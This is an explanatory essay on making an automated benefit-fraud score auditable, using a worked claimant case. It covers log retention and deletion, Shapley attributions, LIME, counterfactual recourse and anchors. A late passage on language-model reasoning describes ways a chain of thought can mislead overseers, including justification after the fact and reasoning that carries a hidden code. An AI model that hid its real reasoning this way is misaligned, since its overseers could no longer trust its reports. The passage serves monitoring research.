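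In the OpenAI case, the publishers wanted the logs and the users wanted them deleted, and Ms M has both interests at different times. The log is her best evidence while she can still appeal, but it is mostly a risk to her once every deadline has passed. The agency should therefore count its retention period from the last date she could challenge the decision, provided this satisfies the legal minimum. It also needs to be able to suspend deletion for one person when a dispute begins, without keeping everyone's records. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build such controls before a court asks for them.

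### Letting people see only what they need

Few people need to read the whole log. Ms M's appeal reviewer needs her entries, and an engineer looking into a slow search may need only times and error codes. Schneier and Kelsey encrypted each entry with its own key and labelled it by type, so that a reviewer could receive keys for certain types only. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar method, which lets an auditor open just the three entries under investigation out of a thousand. This method depends on the agency's cooperation, though, and a court that demanded the key for a whole batch could open every entry in it. The agency should also log each time someone reads an entry, since staff who are allowed to see a file may still look at it out of curiosity.

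Identities can be stored separately from the rest of the log. The score log then identifies Ms M only by a case number, and a different team keeps the table that links the number to her. An analyst could compare thousands of scores without learning whose they were. This works less well for the assistant's messages, because the documents in the prompt contain her name and address.

For those, the agency can redact, or black out, details that a reader does not need. It should redact a copy and keep the original encrypted. If it removed details from the only version, nobody could later find out what the assistant had received. Redaction is imperfect, because someone who knows Ms M might still recognise her from the date of her move and the day her benefit stopped.

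### Deleting an entry without breaking the chain

In the simple chain described above, deleting the text of the second entry would make it impossible to recalculate the 26. The agency can avoid this by building the chain from fingerprints of the entries instead of the entries themselves:

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ eᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

The chain contains only cᵢ, and the text eᵢ is stored separately. When deletion is due, the agency deletes the text and keeps cᵢ, so every later fingerprint can still be recalculated. Without the random number rᵢ, someone could guess the text by computing the fingerprints of "lives alone" and "lives with others" and seeing which one matched. The agency must delete rᵢ together with the text. It must also remove Ms M from the table of case numbers, or the times of the remaining entries would still be traceable to her.

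Backups complicate deletion, but if the agency encrypts each entry with an independent random key, it can make every backup copy of an entry unreadable by destroying that entry's key. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the software derives all the keys from one master secret, so anyone who holds the secret can recreate a destroyed key. An agency using that design also has to find and delete the encrypted copies.

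An auditor might still suspect the agency of using routine deletion to remove something embarrassing. Crosby and Wallach propose a remedy called safe deletion. Applied here, each entry would carry the date until which the agency must keep it, and each branch of the tree would carry the latest date among its entries. When the agency deletes a branch, it keeps the branch's fingerprint and date, so the auditor can check that every entry underneath was due for deletion. The agency can't change the dates after writing the entries, so it needs a separate list of people whose appeals have extended the retention period. Any audit that relies on the entries has to take place before the agency deletes them.

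## Explaining a score by dividing it among its inputs

Even a complete log of Ms M's case holds only her inputs, the formula and the result. To tell an overseer how much each input contributed to the 0.75, the agency needs a *feature attribution*, an explanation that divides a score among its inputs. The contribution of living alone is easy to state because it always adds 0.05. The extra 0.30 for the late report and the change of address combined is harder to divide. The Dutch state secretary could not separate this kind of joint effect for parliament. The best-known attribution methods divide such effects using a rule from game theory.

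### Shapley's rule

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the gains from a cooperative game among players who contribute different amounts. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee may add little alone but a lot alongside a particular colleague. Shapley's solution is equivalent to adding the employees one at a time, noting how much each adds to the profit, and averaging each employee's contribution over every possible order.

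In a scoring model, the inputs are the players and the score is the profit. An input that has not yet "arrived" takes its value from a *reference case*, the person or population with which the attribution compares Ms M. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have Ms M's values and the others have the reference case's values. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

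Take a reference case with none of Ms M's three features, who scores 0.10. Three inputs can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Late report adds | Change of address adds | Living alone adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, address, alone | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Late, alone, address | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Alone, late, address | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Address, late, alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
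| Address, alone, late | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Alone, address, late | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.35** | **0.25** | **0.05** |

The averages add up to 0.65, the gap between 0.10 and 0.75. The extra 0.30 is credited to whichever of the late report and the move is added second, so on average each gets half of it.

Only this rule satisfies all four of these conditions. The contributions must add up to the whole gap. An input that never changes the score must get nothing. Two inputs with interchangeable effects must get equal amounts. If a formula is the sum of two simpler ones, each input's contribution must be the sum of its contributions to those two. The last two conditions determine how to split the disputed 0.30. Treated as a separate formula, it depends on the late report and the move in the same way, so each gets 0.15.

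That convention is reasonable, but the model itself does not attribute half of the 0.30 to the late report. Someone who rejected the third condition could divide the 0.30 differently and still describe the formula correctly.

### The same score with a different reference case

We can also use as the reference case a claimant who has moved, but who reported on time and doesn't live alone. This claimant scores 0.20, so the gap to explain is 0.55. Because both claimants have moved, the change of address contributes nothing, and the whole 0.30 is attributed to the late report, in addition to its own 0.20.

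| Reference case | Its score | Late report | Change of address | Living alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Has moved | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.05 |

The fuller notice to Ms M gave two main reasons for her high score, the late report and the move. With the second reference case, the move is no longer on the list, although neither the model nor her file has changed. If the notice used this list, she would have no reason to mention the phone call in which she reported her new address.

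Both rows are correct. The first explains why she scored higher than a claimant with none of these features, and the second explains why she scored higher than someone else who had moved. An overseer who sees only the contributions cannot tell which comparison produced them, so the agency should log the reference case with every attribution.

This is why the claim that Shapley's rule is the only fair one can mislead. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) points out that the proof starts from a given v, so the rule is unique only once someone has decided what happens to the missing inputs. The paper also points out that researchers have defined v in many ways, with very different results.

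There may not be a neutral reference case that would solve the problem. Setting every input to zero may not be neutral, because the meaning of zero depends on how a programmer coded the data. In an example from Chen, Covert and colleagues, two models are equivalent except for how they code sex. Being male contributes 0 to the prediction if men are coded as 0, and −10 if they are coded as 1.

Many tools compare the person with a population instead of one other person, and average the results. If a fifth of the reference claimants had moved and none had any other feature, Ms M's late report would get 0.38 and her move 0.20. Averaging avoids the risk of choosing an unusual individual for the comparison, but someone still has to choose the population.

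### Estimating the values when there are many inputs

Ms M's attribution needed eight scores, one for each combination of her values and the reference case's. Every additional input doubles that number. Explaining one person's score takes about a million scores for a model with 20 inputs and about a million billion for a model with 50.

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to try a random sample of the orders instead of all of them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced a family of other shortcuts called SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. One of these, KernelSHAP, works with any model. It picks random combinations, obtains the model's score for each, and fits a formula in which each input adds a fixed amount. The fit gives most weight to combinations that take either very few or nearly all of their values from the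 person. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights and every combination included, the fitted amounts are the Shapley values.

TreeSHAP works only with decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions such as "more than 10 kilometres from the nursery?", and with models that add up the results of many such trees. Each tree has a limited number of endpoints, so the software can work through those instead of trying every combination of inputs. One version gives exact values for a chosen set of reference cases, and its running time grows with the size of the trees and the number of reference cases.

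Sampling gives slightly different answers each time. Chen, Covert and colleagues measured how quickly the estimates settled for models with 10, 79 and 280 inputs. A version of KernelSHAP that paired each combination with its opposite was fastest for the two smaller models. With 280 inputs, methods that took more samples for the inputs whose effects varied most did better. If two inputs contribute almost equally, a rerun could swap their order in a notice. The agency should therefore save the attribution it used, the number of samples and the random seed, which is the starting number from which the software generates its random choices.

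### Breaking or keeping the links between inputs

With a reference population, the software also needs a rule for choosing whose values to use for the missing inputs. It can draw them from the whole population, regardless of Ms M's values for the inputs already included. This breaks the correlations among inputs and can create impossible combinations, such as someone who lives alone in a household of four. It can instead draw only from people who resemble her on those inputs. This keeps the correlations but is much harder, because few people may match her on several inputs at once.

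The choice matters most when an input is a proxy for a protected trait. Suppose a simpler model starts every claimant at 0.10, adds 0.40 for a change of address and uses no other input. Half the claimants have moved, and in this extreme case they are exactly the foreign nationals. The average score is 0.30, so each foreign national scores 0.20 above average.

| | Change of address | Nationality |
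|---|---|---|
| Correlations broken | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correlations kept | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the software keeps the correlations, nationality gets half the credit because it reveals that the person has moved. This can alert an equality regulator to a proxy that doesn't show in the first row. But the second row would be exactly the same if the model used nationality and ignored the address, so the regulator can't tell from it whether a model uses a protected trait or a proxy for it. Breaking the correlations makes the difference visible, because nationality would get the whole 0.20 if the model used it and ignored the address.

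Sundararajan and Najmi object to keeping correlations because someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a trait it does not use. Their model of diabetes progression did not use seven of the ten available inputs, yet all seven received credit.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that breaking the correlations between inputs and keeping them each have their use. They trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods, and then set the top-ranked inputs to their average values one at a time. Following the ranking that broke the correlations lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. This was almost bound to happen with this kind of model, since that method ranks inputs by how much setting them to the average changes the score. In a second experiment,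 they looked for the genes that determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. Keeping the correlations worked better there, finding more of the genes, because the aim was to learn about the data rather than the model.

For Ms M's notice, the agency should break the correlations, because she needs to know what its formula used. An auditor looking for discrimination should do the calculation both ways, though keeping the correlations requires data on nationality even if the model never uses it. Simply checking which inputs correlate with nationality would also reveal many proxies.

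The labels can confuse an auditor. "Interventional" usually means that the software breaks the correlations among the inputs, as in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), which also proves that values computed this way can be uninformative about complex models. But *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the word for a method that follows the causes and effects among the inputs. An auditor should ask how the software fills in missing values rather than rely on the label.

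### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is slightly older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case by switching off random inputs, and obtains the model's score for each copy. It then fits a simple model to those scores, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives copies close to the original more influence. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

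L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where L measures how badly g matches the real model f, πₓ is the weight given to copies near the case x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weights in g are the explanation.

LIME only requires the ability to submit altered cases to a model and receive scores, so it works without access to the model's internals. In 2016, explaining one prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the case, took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction from an image-recognition network took about ten minutes.

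Someone has to decide which cases count as "near" Ms M's, and the choice changes the weights. Suppose that switching off an input means she no longer has that feature. If all eight combinations count equally, the fitted weights are 0.35 for the late report, 0.25 for the move and 0.05 for living alone, the same as the Shapley values. If only Ms M and the three copies that differ from her in one input count, the weights are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.05. These add up to 0.95, more than the gap of 0.65, because removing either the late report or the move removes the whole 0.30, which is therefore counted twice. The second set of weights correctly describes what happens if one input changes, but it cannot be used to divide her score among the inputs.

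The simple model may also fit badly. When all eight combinations count equally, it gives Ms M a score of 0.675 instead of 0.75. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring the fit and reporting it with the explanation, and an agency should do this routinely. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual settings do not guarantee that the contributions add up to the score. KernelSHAP is essentially the same regression with settings that guarantee it.

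### Gradient methods

A gradient measures how fast a score changes when one input changes slightly. Neural networks are built so that software can calculate the gradients for all inputs at once, which makes gradient-based methods fast. But gradients on their own can miss important inputs. Suppose a score rises with every day an income report is late, up to ten days, and then stays level. For a report 20 days late, one more day makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the lateness seems not to matter.

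*Integrated gradients* avoids this by measuring the gradient all the way from the reference case to the person. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the contribution of input i as

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the person, x′ is the reference case and F is the model. As α goes from 0 to 1, the inputs move in a straight line from the reference case's values to the person's. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the contributions add up to the difference between the two scores.

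When the reference case has none of Ms M's features, the gradient for the late report is 0.20 + 0.30α. Its average is 0.35, the same as the Shapley value. The intermediate points make little sense for her, though, because a person has either moved or not.

The two methods can also disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference case of zeros, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, whereas Shapley's rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. Other researchers later found counterexamples to early claims that integrated gradients was the only method meeting certain conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides new sets of conditions that only integrated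 gradients meets.

Integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, while a single order of arrival in Shapley's method takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. But integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly, which rules out decision trees. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, so the agency could not use it on a rented language model unless the vendor provided the gradients.

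### From attributions to principal reasons

American lenders have to turn such numbers into the principal reasons on a refusal notice. The law does not closely define what makes a reason "principal" (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, 2019), so much depends on the lender's procedure. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The lender chooses a reference applicant whom the model would approve, and uses Shapley's rule to divide the difference in risk between that applicant and the refused one among the model's inputs. It then reports the largest contributions as reasons. In practice a lender links each factor to a *reason code*, which stands for a set phrase such as "length of credit history".

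The arithmetic leaves the lender with several decisions, starting with how to group the inputs. Nair and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated credit card applications with ten inputs, several of which measured nearly the same thing. For one applicant, whose predicted risk of default was 86 per cent, they calculated the contributions twice, first for each input and then for five groups:

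| Rank | Ten separate inputs | Five groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accounts 30 days overdue: 31% | Overdue payments: 76% |
| 2 | Amount overdue: 29% | Age of credit history: 30% |
| 3 | Age of credit history: 27% | None |
| 4 | Accounts 60 days overdue: 17% | None |

(The percentages are shares of the difference in risk. They add up to more than 100 because the applicant's balances and use of credit counted slightly in their favour.)

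Grouping turns a notice with four reasons, three of them about overdue payments, into one with two distinct reasons. But a group can be too broad to help. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) warn in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that a large contribution from "revolving credit", such as credit cards, does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or their limit too low. They also point out that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its inputs' separate values, so the lender has to calculate it directly.

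The choice of reference applicant probably matters more. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues used an applicant with a 1.6 per cent risk of default, although the model would have approved anyone with a risk of up to 25 per cent. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for someone close to the approval line. A refusal notice should explain why the applicant was not approved and help them see where they fell short, which has little to do with how they differ from an ideal customer. The official commentary on Regulation B does not settle the matter, since one example compares the applicant with people who scored at or just above the passing mark and another compares them with all applicants.

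Even when the reference applicants all passed only narrowly, the choice among them can change the explanation. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov simulated a lender and compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed. Replacing 50 chosen at random with the 50 the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of refusals. Because they had written the simulation, they could also replace the trained model with the true risk formula, which changed the leading reason in only about 7 per cent of cases. The rates for a real lender could be quite different, but a lender that checks its model carefully and picks its reference applicants casually may be neglecting the choice that affects its explanations more.

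One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of their credit limit. Compared with the random group, overdue payments contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in log-odds (a rescaled form of the probability of default), and revolving credit slightly helped the applicant. Everyone in the similar group also had overdue payments but used much less of their limit. Compared with that group, revolving credit became the main reason for the gap, contributing 1.14 against 0.61 for overdue payments. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large.

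The random group also produced a strange second reason, the applicant's credit history of more than 24 years. The simulated risk formula was designed to treat people with a short history as safer if they used much of their credit limit. A real notice citing such a reason would baffle the applicant. Nair and colleagues want lenders to avoid this by constraining the model so that, for example, a longer history can never raise the predicted risk.

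For Ms M, the claimants closest to the line are those who scored 0.35, the highest score that did not lead to a referral. They reported late and live alone, but have not moved. Compared with them, her move accounts for the entire gap of 0.40 and her late report for none of it. The result was the reverse when the reference case had moved. Following the advice to stay close to the line therefore gives the agency a definite answer, but that answer leaves out her late report, without which she would not have been referred.

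The lender must also decide how many reasons to list. The commentary on Regulation B sets no fixed number, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Treating four as a target can pad a notice with minor reasons. For another of Nair and colleagues' applicants, the age of the credit history and recent credit inquiries made up 96 per cent of the gap, and the fourth group contributed only half a per cent, so a sensible lender would list only the first two.

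Cutting the list of reasons can also remove the most useful one. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with overdue payments, which add 3 to the risk score, and many credit inquiries, which add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4, but only in combination. Shapley's rule assigns 2 to each of these two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists the overdue payments and the inquiries. But correcting the heavy use of credit alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the heavy use of credit was a mistake in the file, the applicant would have no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would include it, unless the applicant had two more problems worth over 2 each.

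Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes alone would fix the problem in this example but fail in others. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the lender has to justify its ranking by the purpose of the notice, because the ranking cannot be determined mathematically.

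The agency can avoid part of the problem by treating the late report and the move as one group. It told Ms M in its notice that together they added 0.60 to a starting score of 0.10. This is true however the extra 0.30 is divided, and naming both facts lets her check them. The figure still depends on the reference case, so the agency was right to state the starting score. The caseworker stopped her benefit because the report of her new address was missing. None of these methods covers that reason, and the agency can take it only from the log.

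## Explaining a score by what would have changed it

An attribution divides Ms M's score of 0.75 among her inputs, but it doesn't show which inputs she needed to change to stay below 0.60. A *counterfactual explanation* gives changes to the inputs that would have changed the output. One for Ms M is "If your income report had arrived on time, you would have scored 0.25, and we would not have referred you."

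*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations tell people what would have changed an automated decision about them. The idea appeals to lawyers because the organisation does not have to disclose its model or explain how it works, which avoids most disputes over trade secrets. The person also gets a fact to check. The CJEU made a similar suggestion in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

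### Searching for the smallest change

The software looks for input values that are as close as possible to the person's own and produce the desired score. Wachter and colleagues write this as

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person, x′ is the altered version of the person, f is the model and y′ is the desired score. The first term is a penalty for missing that score, and the software increases λ until x′ comes close enough to it. The second term is the distance between x and x′:

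d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k usually varies from person to person. Dividing by it puts income in pounds and age in years on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences also favours answers that change only a few inputs.

The choice of distance measure can determine which explanation a person receives. Suppose that 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claimants reported late and 2,000 moved. Most claimants did neither, so the median absolute deviation of both inputs is zero and the formula fails because it divides by zero. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) uses the standard deviation in such cases, which is 0.30 for late reports and 0.40 for moves. The distance is then 3.3 for changing the report and 2.5 for changing the address. The software would give Ms M her address as the explanation, merely because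 moving is more common than reporting late.

### Several true answers

| Single change | Her score | Referred? |
|---|---|---|
| Income report on time | 0.25 | No |
| No change of address | 0.35 | No |
| Not living alone | 0.70 | Yes |

Either of the first two changes would have been enough, and the agency chooses which one she hears about. If it mentions only the address, she will confirm that she moved and may give up. But if her report was on time and the online portal stamped it with the wrong date, she would find that error only if the agency mentioned the report. An agency that wanted to avoid complaints about its portal could mention the address every time without saying anything false. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns that decision makers can use this choice to serve their own interests.

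Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, but there may be too many to list. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that counterfactuals of the kind guaranteed to exist can be very numerous when inputs take many values. Each extra counterfactual also reveals more of the model. Ms M could work out the agency's entire formula from the starting score in her notice and the three scores in the table.

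Like an attribution, a counterfactual explains only the score and not the caseworker's decision.

### Changes that nobody can make

Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. According to the method, two black students would have had an average predicted grade if they had scored higher on the exam and been white.

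This is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the model treats people differently by race. The agency should therefore remove impossible changes from the advice it gives claimants but keep them in the version for overseers. A counterfactual that leaves out race does not show that the model ignores race. The white students' counterfactuals never mentioned it, although they came from the same model.

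Ms M cannot undo her move or her late report either. Both statements are still useful to her as an account of what happened, but advice has to be about something she can do next.

### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define *recourse* as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. Some inputs never change, and others change in only one direction. For example, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For models that add up weighted inputs, the paper's software searches every permitted combination of changes. It either lists the easiest ones that would change the decision or proves that none would.

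Ustun and colleagues tested it on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Several versions of a model were almost equally accurate, but only some gave every refused customer a way to be accepted. The obstacle was an input that recorded whether a customer had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that records recent defaults. Ms M's agency faces the same choice. She can lower her score by reporting on time next month if the model's input is whether her latest report was late, but not if it is whether she has ever reported late.

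Training data also affects how much a person must change to get a favourable result. When Ustun and colleagues left everyone under 35 out of the training data for another credit model, the typical young adult had to move at least one input by 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages.

### Why advice needs a causal model

A counterfactual changes some inputs and holds the others fixed, which is often impossible in practice. Suppose another claimant reports late and lives alone but has not moved, so she scores 0.35. Under the formula, she would score 0.30 if she stopped living alone. But if she does this by moving in with her sister, her address also changes, so her score rises to 0.70 and the agency refers her.

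Side effects can also make a goal easier to reach. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. With the balance held fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. If people save 30 per cent of what they earn, a salary of $85,000 is enough, because the raise also adds $3,000 to the balance.

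Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the *action* that takes the least effort, instead of the nearest set of inputs. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each input responds to the others. The software uses these equations to work out what is particular to this person, applies the action, and recalculates every input that depends on it. In a test on German credit data, the usual method's advice to a 32-year-old man amounted to waiting six years, while the causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. For 50 refused applicants, following the usual advice took on average 39 per cent more effort than following the causal advice with one type of model, and 65 per cent more with another. However, the researchers chose the measure of effort and estimated the causal equations themselves, so real applicants might not save as much effort.

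The equations are the weak point because, as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out, the true causal model is rarely known, and a wrong one can produce advice that doesn't work. Wachter and colleagues argue that people who only want to check their data do not need a causal model. This seems right, since correcting a wrong date on Ms M's income report doesn't change her address or household. An agency can therefore issue counterfactuals now for checking a record, but it should be much more careful about presenting them as advice.

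### Advice that expires

People often need months to act on advice, and the organisation may retrain its model in the meantime. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often advice still works after the model changes. They generated counterfactuals for small neural networks on four datasets, then tested the counterfactuals on models they had changed in eight ways, such as by retraining on different data or altering the network's design.

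Advice from Wachter and colleagues' method still worked on 52 per cent of the changed models for home-equity credit, and on 68 per cent for the dataset where it did best. Yet the eight kinds of change to the models reversed only 1 to 5 per cent of their ordinary predictions on average. The method looks for the smallest change to a person's details that would get them accepted, so people who follow its advice end up just past the threshold, where a slight shift in the model is enough to reject them again. A lender could retrain its model, see that almost nobody's result had changed, and not realise that its earlier advice no longer worked for about half the people who followed it.

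Other methods leave a margin for changes to the model. RobX produced advice that worked on practically all the changed credit models, but the advice required changes more than twice as large. Another method, APΔS, reached 95 per cent on the credit data with smaller changes than the ordinary method, but only 59 per cent on tumour data. An organisation therefore has to test its method on its own data and on the kinds of update it makes. The tests assumed that people followed the advice exactly and that nothing else about them changed.

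Advice about what would change a score may well be less reliable in real conditions. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) found that even methods designed to leave a margin became less reliable over time when the population followed a trend. Missing data also weakens advice. *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) found that, with one input missing, the median validity of advice was 71 per cent for ordinary methods and 86 per cent for robust ones.

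Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours programmers who are active on the code-sharing site GitHub. If the employer tells rejected applicants to be more active, some will use tools that generate activity automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the next model stops rewarding it. Advice to get a relevant degree is more likely to keep working, because the degree makes applicants more skilled. Reporting on time is probably more like the GitHub activity, since a punctual report can contain as many errors as a late one.

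A lender that has kept a copy of the old model could promise to judge returning applicants by it for, say, a year. That would protect applicants if the model is retrained, but not if the explanation relied on wrong causal assumptions.

### Anchors: rules that fix the result

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, take the opposite approach and ask which of a person's features are enough to keep the result the same, whatever happens to the rest. An *anchor* is a rule such as "anyone who reported late and moved is referred". Two numbers describe a rule A:

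precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

Here z is a randomly drawn case. Precision is the share of cases satisfying the rule that get the same result as the person, and coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. The method looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach a set precision, usually 95 per cent. These are the figures for Ms M's month:

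| Rule | Claimants it covers | Referred | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 10% |
| Moved | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 20% |
| Reported late and moved | 200 | 200 | 100% | 2% |
| Reported late, moved and lives alone | 62 | 62 | 100% | 0.62% |

The third rule is the anchor. The fourth is just as precise but covers fewer people, because it includes a condition that makes no difference. With a large model, the software can't check every rule, so it adds one condition at a time, keeps the most promising candidates, and estimates their precision from samples.

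Precision and coverage both depend on how the software draws its cases. If it gave each feature a 50 per cent chance of being present, the first rule's precision would rise from 20 to 50 per cent and the anchor's coverage from 2 to 25 per cent. The agency should draw the cases from its real claimants and record that it did so.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what models would do with new cases. After seeing one anchor, the students got 93 to 100 per cent of their predictions right, depending on the task. After one LIME explanation, they got 58 to 98 per cent right. The students with anchors attempted fewer predictions, apparently because they could tell when a rule did not apply. Caseworkers might do worse than these students, and predicting a model's output is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong.

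Anchors work badly near a threshold, where almost any change reverses the result. In one such case, from a model that predicts income, the anchor was a rule with nine conditions that applied to hardly anyone else.

### What each explanation is good for

| Explanation | Ms M's case | What an overseer learns | What Ms M learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Late report 0.35, move 0.25, living alone 0.05, compared with a claimant with none of these features | Which inputs raised the score, and by how much | Which facts counted against her |
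| Counterfactual | On time: 0.25; no move: 0.35 | How easily the result could have been different | Which error in her record would overturn the referral |
| Anchor | Everyone who reported late and moved is referred | What policy the model applies, and to how many people | That other people like her were also referred |

An attribution can mislead Ms M if she treats it as advice, because living alone has a positive value but changing it would not have helped. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) proposes ranking inputs by the probability that changing them would bring the desired result. In her case, the report and the address would score 100 per cent and living alone would score zero. However, if she gets a counterfactual that mentions only the report, she won't learn that moving counted against her. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can also be uninformative about how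 a complex model treats other cases.

Ms M should get both one-change answers, because each points to a different entry in her file. For an overseer, the anchor is probably the best place to start, because it turns a score into a policy that people can argue about. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' examples, the rule for a model that predicted reoffending included being black and male among its conditions, which an overseer could object to at once. The agency's rule is less obviously wrong, but managers would still have to defend investigating everyone who moves and reports late in the same month.

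## Asking a language model for its reasons

Attributions, counterfactuals and anchors all need a fixed list of inputs to vary. Ms M's agency has such a list for its scoring formula but not for its assistant, which receives thousands of words from her file. However, anyone can ask the assistant in plain language for its reasons, and it will always produce some.

So far the assistant has only summarised files. Suppose the agency considers dropping the formula and having the assistant read each file and recommend whether to refer the claimant. An overseer could then look for the reasons behind a recommendation in four ways.

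### Four ways to get reasons

The easiest way to get a language model's reasons is to ask for them after it has made a recommendation. An explanation given then cannot have helped to produce the recommendation. The model generates it from the file it used for the recommendation, plus the recommendation it must now justify. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested explanations that researchers can check, such as a statement of what would have changed the answer. Their faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, so the paper concludes that people cannot generally trust them.

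Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, often called a *chain of thought*. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next, so the steps can influence the answer. This makes them better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, but they can still mislead. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways in which this happens, each with its own test:

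| What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The prompt has already determined the answer, and the text only justifies it | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra steps to calculate, but the words do not describe the calculation | Delete or alter steps, and check whether the answer changes |
| The choice of words carries a hidden code | Paraphrase the reasoning, and check whether the model does worse |

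An overseer can also ignore the stated reasons, change a fact in the file and see whether the recommendation changes. This experiment can show that the fact mattered even if no explanation mentions it, but not how it mattered.

The last option is to inspect the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can use them to find out what information the model has picked up about a person. To show that the model used this information, they have to change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

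### Hiring recommendations that changed with the name

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models real CVs from IT workers and asked whether to interview each person. They changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant and kept the qualifications the same. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models from the Gemma and Mistral families. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

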